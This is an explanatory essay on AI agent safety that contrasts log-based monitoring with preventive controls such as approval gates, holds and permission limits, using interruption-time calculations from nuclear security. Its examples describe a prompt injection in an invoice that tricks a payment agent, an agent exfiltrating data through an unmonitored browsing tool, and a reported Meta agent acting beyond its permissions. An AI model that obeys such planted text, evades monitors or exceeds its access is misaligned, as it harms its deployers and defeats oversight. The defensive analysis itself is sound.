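# Detecting harm or preventing it: monitoring, deterrence and preventive control in AI safety

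## What is the difference between recording harm and stopping it?

People who run AI systems have two broad ways to deal with harmful behaviour. Monitoring means watching what a system does and acting on what is found. Preventive control means blocking harmful actions before they take effect, for example by using a lock, withholding a permission or requiring approval. Most organisations use some of each, and much of the debate about AI safety concerns how far monitoring can replace prevention.

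The difference matters more now that AI models act on behalf of their users. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, an expert review of AI safeguards, noted that AI systems could already make purchases, send emails and execute code (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). When a chatbot gives a bad answer, a person still decides whether to act on it, but an agent with access to a bank account can move money without anyone's approval unless somebody builds in an approval step.

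### One bad payment, four arrangements

Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its files, email and payment account so that it can handle supplier invoices. An email arrives that looks like one from a regular supplier. The attached invoice is for €40,000 and gives a new bank account, and it contains a line of text telling any AI system that reads it to treat the account as verified. At 16:10 the agent is ready to pay. The line of text is a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker plants in material the agent will read. For models released up to July 2025, attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time, according to developers' figures collected by Bengio and colleagues.

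Suppose first that the agent pays, and the software around it writes the payment to a log. An accountant reads the log at nine the next morning, notices the unfamiliar account and calls the supplier, who never sent an invoice. The accountant can now reconstruct what happened, including the email that started it, but the money has been gone for nearly seventeen hours.

A program that scans the log continuously would do better. It raises an alarm at 16:14 because the payment is large and the account is new, and the accountant phones the bank. The €40,000 has already left, but the bank has a better chance of recalling a transfer after four minutes than after a night. The accountant can also freeze the agent's access before it pays a second forged invoice waiting in the inbox.

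With an approval step, the agent can request a transfer, but the payment system holds any transfer to a new account until a person confirms it. The accountant calls the supplier and rejects the request, so no money moves. Honest changes of bank details also have to wait for the accountant.

The company could also give the agent no power to pay. The agent would read invoices and draft a list, and a person would make the transfers from a separate account. The forged invoice might still fool that person, but no text in it could make the agent move money, because the payment system rejects any transfer from the agent's account. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) makes the same point about email, which an agent cannot send without permission to do so. The paper contrasts this with writing a rule into the agent's instructions. An agent told never to pay unverified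 accounts will probably pay fewer of them, but nothing stops the payment if the agent breaks the rule, which is what a prompt injection tries to make it do.

### The terms

Auditors and security engineers sort safeguards by what they do and when. A preventive control, such as the approval step or the missing permission, stops a harmful action from taking effect. A detective control, such as the morning log review or the 16:14 alarm, finds a harmful action while it is happening or afterwards. A corrective control, such as the call to the bank, a shutdown, a restore from backup or a product recall, limits or repairs damage once somebody has found it.

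A detective control does not repair any harm by itself. The University of Exeter's *Risk Control Types Guidance* includes this in its definition, which says that detective controls need corrective controls to follow them up. How much of the €40,000 the alarm saves depends on what the accountant and the bank do in the next half hour.

Deterrence prevents harm when an actor refrains because it expects to be caught and to end up worse off. If the forger had believed that the company traced every payment and prosecuted every fraud, they might never have sent the email. Keeping records strengthens that belief, so a detective control can prevent harm indirectly, though how well it works depends a good deal on the actor.

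Institutions that handle money tend to put prevention first. The information security handbook of the FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators, tells banks to give each user the fewest privileges the job requires, to split sensitive tasks between several people, and to add levels of approval as decisions become more critical. Where an application does not allow a bank to split duties, the handbook suggests reviewing activity logs as a "compensating" control, one that adjusts for a weakness elsewhere. Similarly, the US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) put new emphasis on prioritising preventive controls. Both documents concern human organisations, and neither establishes what suits an AI agent that may take thousands of steps in a single task. But the first arrangement above can fairly be described as log review used as a fallback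 for when duties cannot be separated.

A monitor is a person or program, often another AI model, that reviews an agent's actions or written reasoning and flags anything suspicious. In blocking review, also called synchronous monitoring, the monitor must approve an action before the agent can execute it. In delayed review, also called asynchronous or offline monitoring, the monitor reviews actions after the agent has executed them, sometimes seconds later and sometimes a night later.

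Kaptein and colleagues define the distinction using an agent's path, which is the series of steps it has completed, each with an input and a known output. The agent then proposes a next step, whose output is not yet known. Blocking review evaluates the proposed step in light of the path so far and can refuse it. Delayed review evaluates the step after it has become part of the path, so it can only detect and record a violation. Kaptein and colleagues call the choice between the two the most consequential decision in building such a system, and they treat delayed review as a fallback for when blocking is unavailable. This happens fairly often. For example, a company that rents an agent from an outside provider may receive its logs but be unable to intercept its actions. The two are also easy to combine, because a system that checks every action beforehand also produces a full log.

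Delayed review records harm after it has happened, while a preventive control tries to stop it beforehand. The distinction is rough, because a quick review can still help prevent harm from the next payment, and a preventive control can mistakenly let a harmful payment through.

### How monitoring of an AI agent works

Monitoring starts with a log. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents and defences against them, recommends recording the prompts an agent receives, the documents it retrieves along with their sources and versions, every tool call with its arguments and results, and every decision by the software that enforces the rules. Entries should have synchronised timestamps, and the log should be append-only and tamper-evident, so that nobody can rewrite an old entry unnoticed. For the payment agent, such a log would show the email arriving, the agent opening the invoice, and the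 request to pay.

The order of the entries matters as much as their content, because many violations do not show up in any single step. Reading a customer database and emailing an outside address can each be part of an agent's job, but Kaptein and colleagues point out that the first followed by the second may be a data leak.

Few companies could pay people to read all this, so software does the first pass. A simple program can learn which tools the agent normally uses and how often, and raise an alert when, say, the number of deletions jumps. A second AI model can read the agent's actions and judge whether they fit the task, which fixed rules cannot do. It may also read the agent's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they act. A person usually gets involved when an alert fires. *SoK* suggests that the alert should include the relevant text, the action's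 proposed effect and the monitor's level of confidence, so that the person can triage it quickly. In the meantime, the software can pause the tools that change anything in the outside world, switch the agent to a dry run, or require human approval for each step.

Many of these tools can work either before or after an action takes place. The full International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups under "monitoring and control" both filters that remove harmful content from a model's output and the logging of abnormal activity. Some developers already run monitors over their own agents, but readers can't tell from the word "monitoring" in their documents whether a monitor can stop anything. For that, they need to know what happens to the action while the monitor checks it.

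The natural place for a blocking check on an agent is the point where its software hands a request to a tool. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) observes that a program can still inspect the action there before it has any outside effect. It proposes four conditions that make a rule a strong candidate for enforcement at this point: the event is visible before execution, the rule is definite enough to apply, the interruption is tolerable in practice, and later review would come too late. A rule that a person must confirm payments to new accounts meets all four. Requiring the agent's emails to suppliers to be courteous is a weaker candidate, because courtesy is hard to define and a curt email does little harm before someone reads it in a weekly sample.

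### Control, oversight and where the system ends

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) tries to distinguish "oversight" from "control", which policy documents on AI often treat as the same thing. The distinction matters partly because laws such as the EU AI Act require human oversight, and a vague requirement allows arrangements that reassure people without providing any supervision.

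In their scheme, control consists of technical and operational measures that act before or during operation and aim to prevent failures. Oversight either comes after the fact or is a function of policy and governance, and it serves to detect failures, remedy them, or create incentives against future ones. They draw on research into company boards, where control means the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight means watching what others do without doing it oneself.

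Some oversight does aim at prevention. Manheim and Homewood's examples include anomaly detection, where nobody watches continuously but an alert brings in a person who can step in, and red-teaming, where testers attack a system before its release to find its faults. Neither prevents harm until somebody acts on the finding, so they conclude that preventive oversight ultimately requires control. When the 16:14 alarm sounds, the accountant can stop the second payment if they are able to freeze the agent's access. If only the IT department can do that and its staff have gone home, the agent pays the second invoice too.

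Manheim and Homewood's terms only partly match the auditors'. They usually class an auditor's detective controls as oversight. They class shutdown procedures as control because a shutdown acts while the system is running, whereas an auditor would class a shutdown that follows an alarm as corrective.

Whether an intervention comes before or after harm depends on where the system ends. Manheim and Homewood illustrate this with an automated production line and a human quality inspector who rejects bad products. If a manager treats the line and the inspector as separate, the inspector exercises oversight of the line, and rejecting a product that is already defective is a remedy. If the manager treats them as one system with a human in the loop, the inspection is part of the system's control and keeps the defective product from getting out. The factory operates the same way in both cases. The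 inspection protects the customer from the defective product but cannot recover the steel wasted in making it.

Manheim and Homewood regard the choice as a management decision that can affect how people run the system. The same question arises inside AI models that reason in writing. Such a model may write an unacceptable answer in its reasoning and discard it before replying, so the filtering happens after the answer first appears. They grant that the classification is arguable, but they count the whole reasoning model as the system and the filtering as control, because it acts on the output before the user receives it.

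Whether a safeguard on the payment agent prevents harm depends on what counts as the harm. The company fears losing €40,000 for good. The approval step can prevent that loss, while the morning log only records it. The alarm is harder to classify. If the bank can still recall the transfer at 16:14, the lasting loss has not happened yet, and the accountant's phone call may prevent it. If the transfer became final when the agent sent it, the alarm came four minutes after the harm. Hardly anyone at the company would define the harm as the agent's decision to pay a fraudster, but under that definition even the approval step would come too late, because the decision precedes it.

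## Why can a record of harm not prevent that harm?

An accountant who opens the log at nine in the morning cannot use it to stop a payment that left at 16:10 the day before. This does not mean that monitoring cannot help with prevention at all, though people sometimes draw that conclusion.

1. A record of an event exists only once the event has begun.
2. An effect cannot come before its cause, so a record can affect only what happens after somebody makes it.
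3. To prevent an event is to bring it about that the event never happens.
4. A record therefore cannot prevent the event it records. It can reduce harm only by affecting something still to come.

Fernandes (2022), in *How to explain the direction of time*, notes that we have records of the past but not of the future, and compares this to the way smoke spreads through a room but never gathers back together. Forecasts are no exception, because they are based on things that already exist. Fraud software might give a payment a 90% chance of being forged before any money leaves, but it bases that forecast on evidence such as the invoice and records of earlier frauds, and the forecast may be wrong.

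When a harm takes time, a record made after it has begun can still help limit it. If an agent spends three hours copying a customer database to an outside server, a log entry from the first minute can help somebody stop the transfer before most of the data is copied.

Nothing the accountant does later can change the fact that the money left at 16:10, even if an effect can come before its cause. Philosophers still debate whether it can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001), Michael Dummett defended the idea in 1954 and Antony Flew held that it was contradictory. In 1956 Max Black objected that once the supposed effect has happened, somebody could prevent the later "cause". Most defenders of backward causation also deny that a later event could change the past. They think it could at most have helped to make the past what it was.

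The philosopher Phil Dowe's account of prevention helps to show what a record can do. His *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects* gives a sufficient condition for one event to prevent another: the first event happens, the second does not, and the first interferes with a process already under way that would otherwise have caused the second. Dowe's example is a person who stops a terrorist attack by blowing up the terrorists' van. When the accountant freezes the agent's access at 16:20, the freeze meets the condition for the second forged invoice, because the agent was working through the inbox and would have paid it. The freeze does not meet the condition for the first payment, because that payment happened.

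In this example, the freeze interferes with the agent, while the accountant used the log only to learn that a freeze was needed. So a record cannot prevent harm by itself, but it can help prevent the next harm.

### Five routes from a record to less harm

A record can reduce harm in at least five ways, each of which needs something besides the record.

| Route | What the record can still affect | What else it needs |
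|---|---|---|
| Interruption | The rest of a harmful course of action | Somebody or something able to stop it, and enough time |
| Repair | How much of the damage lasts | A way to undo the damage, such as a bank that can recall a transfer |
| Deterrence | The choices of those who might do harm later | An actor that expects to be caught, and a penalty it wants to avoid |
| Removal | Further harm by the same offender | A way to identify the offender, and the power to exclude it |
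| Learning | Similar harm by anyone | Somebody who works out the cause and changes the system |

Deterrence works through an expectation of punishment, which people base on past events such as last year's prosecutions. That expectation can stop a forger before any record of the forgery exists, so deterrence is consistent with the rule that causes come before their effects.

Removing an offender works even if no penalty would deter them, but with an AI agent it is not obvious whom to remove. The company can revoke the access of an agent that was fooled by a forged invoice. But if the company starts a new agent on the same model with the same permissions, the forger is still free to send another invoice, which may fool the new agent too.

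*Faramesh* (2026), a proposal for a system that authorises an agent's actions before they run, argues that logging and tracing cannot refuse an action because they do not sit on its path, and that alerts, rollbacks and compensating actions come only after the effect. An alert does come too late to prevent the effect that set it off, but a response to it can still prevent later effects, as the frozen second payment shows. *Faramesh* also warns that an agent can act faster than anyone detects it. Whether that happens depends on how long detection and response take compared with the harm.

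The extra components needed to prevent harm are often missing or weak. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not work on AI agents, because people struggle to oversee agents that operate at superhuman speed and scale, and because some actions are irreversible. It adds that effective oversight, where possible, can be expensive and take away the autonomy that made the agent worth using.

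An air accident shows how interruption and learning can fail even when detection works. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that an automatic conflict alert had sounded in the control tower. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) states that the controller responded about six seconds later, roughly 20 seconds before the collision. The controller told the helicopter to pass behind the airliner, but somebody in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind that". The helicopter crew replied that they had the airliner in sight, but flight recordings indicate that they had no idea a collision was coming.

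The alert was also a poor signal. Conflict alerts could be heard in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the crash. Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, cites research estimating that 81–87% of such alerts are nuisance alerts, and warns that this may dull controllers' responses to the ones that matter. In the same research, controllers who acted on a conflict had usually done so before the alert sounded.

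FlightGlobal reported that the NTSB had found 15,214 close encounters between commercial aircraft and helicopters near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024. They were in a reporting system that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, "could have used any time". After one near miss, in which an airplane came within 200 feet of a helicopter, a working group recommended moving or removing the helicopter route. The FAA did neither, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. It closed a stretch of the route after the crash. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) faults the FAA for failing to analyse the data properly or take corrective action in time. The recorded encounters could have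 justified closing the route years earlier, but closing it still required a decision by the FAA.

### Is a monitor that can block still a monitor?

Alan McCann makes a more general case against monitoring in *The Two Boundaries* (2026). He works at Mashin, a company whose workflow system has the kind of design he recommends. McCann distinguishes what a system can do from what its rules and monitors cover. Different people usually define the two at different times, so some capabilities end up with no rule, and some rules address capabilities that the system does not have, which he calls "theater".

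McCann gives the example of an agent that can query a database, send email and browse the web. A filter checks its outgoing email for sensitive information. The agent retrieves sensitive data, encodes it in a web address and opens that address with the browsing tool, which the filter does not check. The data leaves the company even though the email filter worked perfectly.

McCann then argues that observation is not governance. A monitor can detect some violations after they occur, but it can prevent violations only if it has the authority and means to block the system's actions, "at which point it is no longer a monitor" but what McCann calls a governance boundary.

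This makes the claim that monitors cannot prevent violations true by definition, because any monitor that did prevent one would no longer count as a monitor. Other writers use the word more broadly, to include review that can block an action. McCann's own usage also varies. The companion paper *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) describes the gate that checks an agent's requests as "structurally a runtime monitor".

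Either usage is fine, but under McCann's, the claim does not cover monitoring products that can block. Without the definition, the only point left is that someone who can only watch cannot stop anything, which the numbered argument already established.

### The coverage calculation

McCann also objects, regardless of the definition, that a monitor separate from the system it watches will miss some of what the system does. Agents take so many actions that even a small chance of missing each one makes at least one miss likely. Suppose each action has a 1% chance of falling outside the monitor's coverage. The chance that the monitor covers all of *n* actions is 0.99^*n*, so the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99^*n*. That is 63% for 100 actions and 99.996% for 1,000.

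The arithmetic is correct, but it needs three assumptions that often fail.

McCann assumes a monitor that covers 99% of the *pathways* by which a system can act, then treats the uncovered 1% as a 1% chance of missing each *action*. These are different quantities. Suppose a company logs 99 of an agent's 100 tools. The monitor misses half of the agent's actions if the agent does half its work with the unlogged tool, and none if it never uses that tool.

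The 63% figure also assumes that the misses are independent. If logging instead fails for one whole task in every hundred, each action still has a 1% chance of going unseen, but a task of 100 actions has only a 1% chance of containing an unseen one. If the log drops exactly every hundredth entry, every such task contains one. The expected number of unseen actions per task is one in all three cases, but the chance of at least one can be anywhere from 1% to 100%.

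Finally, an action the monitor misses may be harmless. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and the monitor misses harmful actions no more often than others. A task of 100 actions has about a 9.5% chance of including a harmful action, but only about a 0.1% chance of including one that the monitor misses. For ordinary mistakes, then, the chance of unseen harm is far below 63%.

But an attacker who knows about the unwatched browsing tool will send the stolen data through it every time, as in McCann's example. If every harmful action goes through the gap, the monitor catches none of them, and the chance of unseen harm rises from 0.1% to the full 9.5%. The 99% figure is therefore of little use for judging the risk from an attacker, which depends on whether they can find the remaining 1%.

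None of these figures measures prevention, because reading a log the next morning cannot stop the actions it records. The same calculation applies to a preventive control. An approval step that covers 99% of an agent's actions leaves the same 63% chance that at least one of 100 actions goes unchecked.

McCann's remedy is to make every action pass through a single gate. Because no action can bypass the gate, a log kept there would be just as complete as a control that blocks actions there, and a company could use the gate for either purpose or both. McCann's design does both, since the gate also writes each of its decisions into a tamper-evident record.

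### What the proofs establish

McCann's companion paper contains 454 theorems checked in Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. In the paper's model, a program can only request actions, such as fetching a web page or calling a language model. A wrapper runs four checks on each request. If they all pass, it carries out the request and then completes three more stages, one of which records what happened. If any check fails, the wrapper loops forever and never carries out the request.

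The main theorem proves that any program of this kind, including one that runs forever, satisfies a formal safety condition once wrapped. A short lemma shows that an action with no check before it violates the condition, so the condition is not trivial.

Much of the result follows from the definitions. Programs in the model cannot bypass the gate because McCann defined them as only able to make requests. He acknowledges this about a related theorem, which extends the guarantee to programs that supervise other programs, and calls it "a design achievement, not a deep mathematical one".

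The safety condition is also weaker than the phrase "every effect is governed" suggests. It requires a yes-or-no flag to be on before any outside action can happen. The flag turns on at the first check, whatever the answer, and no rule turns it off, so the condition rules out only actions that come before any check. The way McCann wrote the wrapper ensures that every later request gets its own check and that a failed check stops the request. The companion paper separately proves that a refused request produces no outside action.

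The theorems apply to a real system only if its software matches the model and has no hidden way to act. The model leaves out side channels, hardware faults and compromised machines. The theorems also don't establish that a gate's rules are good, and McCann stresses that a gate can enforce a bad rule perfectly. If the payment company's rule is only that the agent may make payments, the gate will let the agent pay the forged invoice.

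*The Two Boundaries* also relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. The theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour will comply with a given policy, unless the policy allows everything or forbids everything. This limits predictions about what arbitrary code will do. The gate avoids the limit by judging one request at a time, and an accountant reading yesterday's log avoids it because the payments have already happened.

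So the proofs support building a gate, but the case against monitoring depends on the definition and the coverage calculation. McCann accepts that several imperfect layers together can be safe enough for many uses, but he wants the gate as a foundation where a single failure would be severe, as in medicine or infrastructure.

### Guards need records too

The best reply to this argument is that a bare record's inability to prevent harm matters little in practice, because hardly anyone relies on a record alone. Banks keep ledgers, but they also have fraud departments, procedures for recalling transfers, and police to call. Most everyday safety works through arrangements like these, and the computer scientist Butler Lampson has made a similar case for computer security. A preventive control does not work by itself either, since the approval step needs an accountant who phones the supplier.

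A preventive control also usually needs a record to determine what to stop. The approval step holds payments to new accounts, and the payment system can identify a new account only by comparing it with the accounts the company has paid before. Without a list of those accounts, the system would have to hold every payment or none.

The same is true of more complicated rules. Kaptein and colleagues give eight example policies for AI agents, and five of them use the record of what the agent has already done. One policy refuses access to personal data unless a check for such data appears earlier in the task. Another enforces an information barrier at a financial institution by stopping an agent that has seen confidential deal data from working with the trading side. This requires a ledger shared by all the agents, because the barrier can be breached even if each agent stays within its own permissions.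 Kaptein and colleagues note that for most rules the software can keep a short running summary instead of rereading the whole history at every step. The summary might include the most sensitive data seen so far, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps taken.

A record that an agent read deal data cannot undo the reading, but it can help block the trade that would have come next. Delayed review can also help, because its findings can inform the checks an agent must pass before its next task.

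People also need detection to find faults in the guard. McCann describes comparing the decisions of Mashin's running system with those of a formal specification on randomly generated requests. On the 188th request, the specification allowed a command that the running system refused because a permission was missing from the system's list. Ordinary tests had not caught the fault. It only blocked legitimate work, but a fault that let harm through would also have stayed hidden until somebody compared the guard's decisions with the right ones.

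The reply is convincing where the other components exist and can act in time. It does not help a company that keeps a log nobody reads. It also assumes that the agent's actions reach the guard and the log. Kaptein and colleagues call this an architectural assumption, because an agent that can run code might write a program that calls a tool directly. Such a call would bypass the approval step and be missing from any log kept at that step.

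## When does detection come early enough to stop the harm?

Whether an alarm leads to action in time depends on how long the harm takes, how long it goes unnoticed and how long people take to respond. Engineers who protect nuclear sites from thieves and saboteurs have used these times in their calculations since the 1970s, and much of their method also works for AI agents.

### How nuclear sites calculate it

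A nuclear site usually can't afford to post guards beside everything worth stealing. *Access Delay*, a chapter in a widely used textbook by Mary Lynn Garcia, formerly of Sandia National Laboratories in the US, gives this as the reason for barriers. Most guards are stationed elsewhere, so the site needs sensors to alert them to an intruder and barriers to delay the intruder until they arrive.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) divides such a system into detection, delay and response. Detection begins when a sensor or guard picks up something suspicious, and ends only when someone has judged the alarm genuine. Delay is anything that slows the intruder down. Response is reaching and stopping the intruder. The IAEA's handbook says that only delay after the first detection helps the guards. An unwatched fence that takes an hour to cut through gives them no extra time, because nobody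 has called them yet.

A chance to detect the intruder is timely if the guards need less time to arrive than the intruder needs to finish. The last timely chance is the critical detection point. Sensors beyond that point can still set off alarms, but the guards will get there after the theft. The IAEA's formula for the probability of interruption therefore counts only the timely chances. If there are *K* of them, and the sensors detect the intruder with probabilities *P*₁ to *P*ₖ, then:

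Probability of interruption = 1 − (1 − *P*₁) × (1 − *P*₂) × … × (1 − *P*ₖ)

The product is the probability that every timely sensor misses, on the assumption that the sensors fail independently.

At Sandia, Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, presented a version that ran on a programmable pocket calculator. The name stands for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. EASI allows for the fact that neither intruders nor guards keep to a timetable. The user enters an average time and a standard deviation for each of the intruder's tasks and for the guards' response. For each sensor, EASI then takes the average margin *μ*, which is the intruder's remaining time minus the response time, and its standard deviation *σ*. It estimates the probability that the guards arrive first as:

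e^(1.7*μ*/*σ*) / (1 + e^(1.7*μ*/*σ*))

If the average margin is zero, the guards have an even chance of arriving in time. EASI also multiplies each sensor's detection probability by the probability that the alarm message gets through.

*EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) works through the case of a saboteur who gets past a fence, crosses open ground in view of a camera and breaks through two locked doors to reach a vital component. The camera has a 30% chance of detecting the saboteur, and the sensor at each door has a 97% chance. Messages reach the guards 90% of the time, and the guards take four minutes on average to respond.

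With these figures, at least one alarm reaches the guards in about 99% of attempts, but they interrupt only 35%. The camera can raise the alarm when the saboteur has 7.6 minutes of work left, which gives the guards plenty of time, but it usually misses the saboteur. The sensor at the first door goes off with 3.6 minutes left, so the guards usually arrive slightly too late. The sensor at the second door goes off six seconds before the saboteur finishes.

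If the site buys a camera with an 80% chance of detection, the guards interrupt 75% of attempts. If it keeps the old camera and cuts the response time to two minutes, they interrupt 91%, because they can now respond in time to an alarm at the first door. Better door sensors would make almost no difference, since the existing ones rarely miss.

*Path Analysis*, a 2011 training exercise from Sandia, has a similar pattern. Attackers try to blow up plutonium in a reactor building. Guards who need 146 seconds to respond have a 54% chance of interrupting them, and guards who need 90 seconds have an 88% chance. Adding barriers around the plutonium that delay the attackers another two minutes raises this to 99%. Then adding a vibration sensor to a fence leaves the chance at 99%.

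Guards who interrupt an attack may still lose the fight, so the IAEA multiplies the probability of interruption by the probability that the guards then defeat the intruder. If these are 80% and 90%, the system stops the attack 72% of the time. Similarly, an engineer may disable an AI agent's account in time, but another program that the agent has already started may carry on without it.

### The same rule for computers

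Winn Schwartau's *Time-based security explained* (1998) brought this way of thinking to computer security. Its rule is *P* > *D* + *R*, meaning that protection time (*P*), or how long the defences delay an attacker, must exceed detection time (*D*) plus response time (*R*).

Schwartau illustrates the rule with a robbery at a jewellery shop. The police need 20 seconds to analyse the call, 20 seconds to contact a car and one to four minutes to drive there. The robbers assume they have two minutes. If the shop window offers no protection, *P* is zero and the shop depends entirely on *D* + *R*, which Schwartau puts at 121 seconds. A window that delayed the robbers for longer than that would satisfy the rule.

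In a 2000 article for Times Higher Education, Schwartau describes the risk to a network in terms of exposure time, the time an intruder has to do damage unhindered. He thinks protection can't be measured and recommends faster detection and reaction so that defenders can rely less on protection. This is sensible when a network's owner doesn't know how long its defences would last. But if an intruder needs only a minute to do the damage, cutting the exposure time from two hours to one hour may make no difference.

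In March 2026, an internal AI agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for about two hours before anyone caught it (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026, *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*). According to press reports at the time, the agent posted technical advice on an internal forum without permission, and an employee who followed it gave engineers access to data they had no authority to see. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data. If so, the harm was limited, but two hours would have been more than enough for an engineer to copy some of the data.

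Ross Anderson's *Locks and Alarms*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, describes the design of a protected building as a sequence: deter, detect, alarm, delay, respond. Detecting an intruder and raising the alarm are separate steps, and attackers can exploit the gap between them. In 2015, burglars drilled through a 20-inch concrete wall at a safe deposit company in Hatton Garden, London, and took £14 million in diamonds. The ringleader had posed as a phone engineer to tamper with the security system, and then jammed the alarm's signal. The wall delayed the burglars, but the delay was little use without an alarm that brought somebody to the scene.

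Anderson also warns that protection times go out of date as tools improve. A typical bank vault is certified to resist attack for ten minutes, but a fire crew with a modern angle grinder can get through in two. A bank that relied on the certificate might wrongly think that an eight-minute response was fast enough.

### A data theft in three steps

Suppose an attacker tricks a company's AI agent into stealing customer records. The agent spends 2 minutes gaining access to the database, 10 minutes copying the records into one encrypted file and 8 minutes uploading the file to the attacker's server. The attacker can't read any of the records until the upload finishes, so the theft succeeds after 20 minutes.

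A monitor checks the agent at the start of each step. It has a 50% chance of detecting the theft at the first check, 60% at the second and 90% at the third. The response time runs from the alarm until somebody stops the agent.

| Step | Chance of detection at the start | Time left | 15-minute response | 30-minute response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain access | 50% | 20 minutes | In time | Too late |
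| Copy records | 60% | 18 minutes | In time | Too late |
| Upload file | 90% | 8 minutes | Too late | Too late |

The theft goes unnoticed only if all three checks miss it. The probability of that is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 2%, so the company notices 98% of thefts.

With a 15-minute response, only the first two checks come early enough to stop a theft. Both miss 20% of attempts (0.5 × 0.4), so the company stops the other 80%. In 18% of attempts, the third check is the first to catch the agent, but the response comes seven minutes after the upload finishes.

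With a 30-minute response, the company never stops a theft, because even an alarm at the very start leads to action ten minutes too late. The company still notices 98% of thefts, so a manager who looked only at the detection rate would see no difference between the two cases.

Schwartau's rule gives the same answer. Protection time is 20 minutes, so a 15-minute response leaves less than 5 minutes for detection. The second check, at minute 2, is the last one that meets this limit, so it is the critical detection point. A 30-minute response would work only if the company detected the theft more than 10 minutes before it began.

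The company can also use the calculation to decide what to improve. Suppose its response takes 15 minutes and it can make only one change. Making the third check perfect would raise the share of thefts the company detects from 98% to 100%, but it would still stop only 80%. Raising the first check's detection chance from 50% to 80% would let it stop 92%. Cutting the response time to 7 minutes would let it respond in time to an alert from any of the three checks, and it would stop 98%.

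These figures hold only if the checks miss thefts independently. If the agent disguises its work in a way that fools the first check, it may well fool the second too. In the worst case, the second check would have caught every theft that the first catches, and a 15-minute response stops only 60% of thefts.

### Delay is a design choice

The company with the 30-minute response could hold every outgoing transfer for 20 minutes before releasing it. The theft would then take 40 minutes. The first two checks would leave 40 and 38 minutes to respond, so the company would again stop 80% of thefts. The third would leave 28 minutes, two fewer than the company needs. With a 23-minute hold, all three checks would leave enough time, and the company would stop 98%.

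The hold achieves this with the same monitor and the same staff. The company that deploys an AI agent can choose some of the time available to stop it, so that time doesn't depend only on how fast the agent works.

Garcia gives similar advice to shopkeepers. She told Purvis (2013), in *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed*, that if the police take 20 minutes to arrive, the shop needs barriers that take more than 20 minutes to get through. If a small shop can't build them, she suggests emptying the till overnight. A company that cannot respond in time could keep the customer records out of the agent's reach.

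A hold helps only if it comes after detection. If the company made the agent wait 20 minutes before starting any task, the three checks would still leave only 20, 18 and 8 minutes. If the hold came between the first step and the second check, it would help only when the first check caught the theft, so a 30-minute response would stop 50% of thefts. A hold just before the data leaves is better because it adds time after every check.

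A hold also works against a fast agent. If the agent did everything 100 times faster, the theft would take 12 seconds instead of 20 minutes, and no human could respond in time without a hold. With a 20-minute hold, each check leaves at least 20 minutes to respond, so a 15-minute response stops 98% of thefts. The hold lasts 20 minutes however fast the agent works, provided that the agent can't change the setting or send the data another way.

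The second condition is often harder to meet. Nuclear planners examine every credible route to a target and rate the site by the route with the lowest probability of interruption. The IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2025) says planners should consider the design inadequate if that probability is too low. If the company holds file uploads but lets the agent put data into web addresses, as in McCann's example, the attacker can send data that way and the 30-minute response won't stop it.

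As with the forged invoice, the result also depends on what counts as harm. If the attacker can read each record as it arrives, damage begins when the upload starts at minute 12. Without a hold, a 15-minute response would then be too late to save all the records, whichever check caught the theft, though it might save some. With a 20-minute hold before the upload, nothing leaves until minute 32, and the same response protects every record in 98% of thefts.

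If nobody acts, a hold ends after 20 minutes and the data leaves, whereas an approval step would keep the data inside the company. An honest transfer arrives 20 minutes late under a hold, but nobody has to spend time approving it. A hold is therefore a reasonable choice for a company that has many transfers and somebody on duty to answer alarms. If nobody is on duty at night, the hold will probably only delay a theft by 20 minutes.

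### The response needs somebody who acts

In the data theft example, the response time was fixed, but in practice it depends on whether somebody reads the alarm, believes it and has the authority to act. The IAEA counts assessing an alarm as part of detection, and assessment can take longer than everything else. Srikumar and Nguyen note that cybersecurity analysts face thousands of alerts each day, many of them false.

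The delay before someone checks an alert can grow quickly. Suppose a monitor produces 15 alerts an hour and one person checks them, taking five minutes each. Every hour brings 75 minutes of work, so the backlog grows by 15 minutes an hour. After four hours, a new alert waits an hour before anyone looks at it, which makes the 15-minute response impossible even though the monitor hasn't slowed down.

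Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, had a warning more than an hour before the harm began. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the case in an October 2013 order. Knight had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers, but a technician had missed the eighth, which still had an old, defective function. On 1 August 2012, between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned an error with this function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

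When the market opened, the eighth server began sending unintended orders. Over about 45 minutes, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades while handling 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

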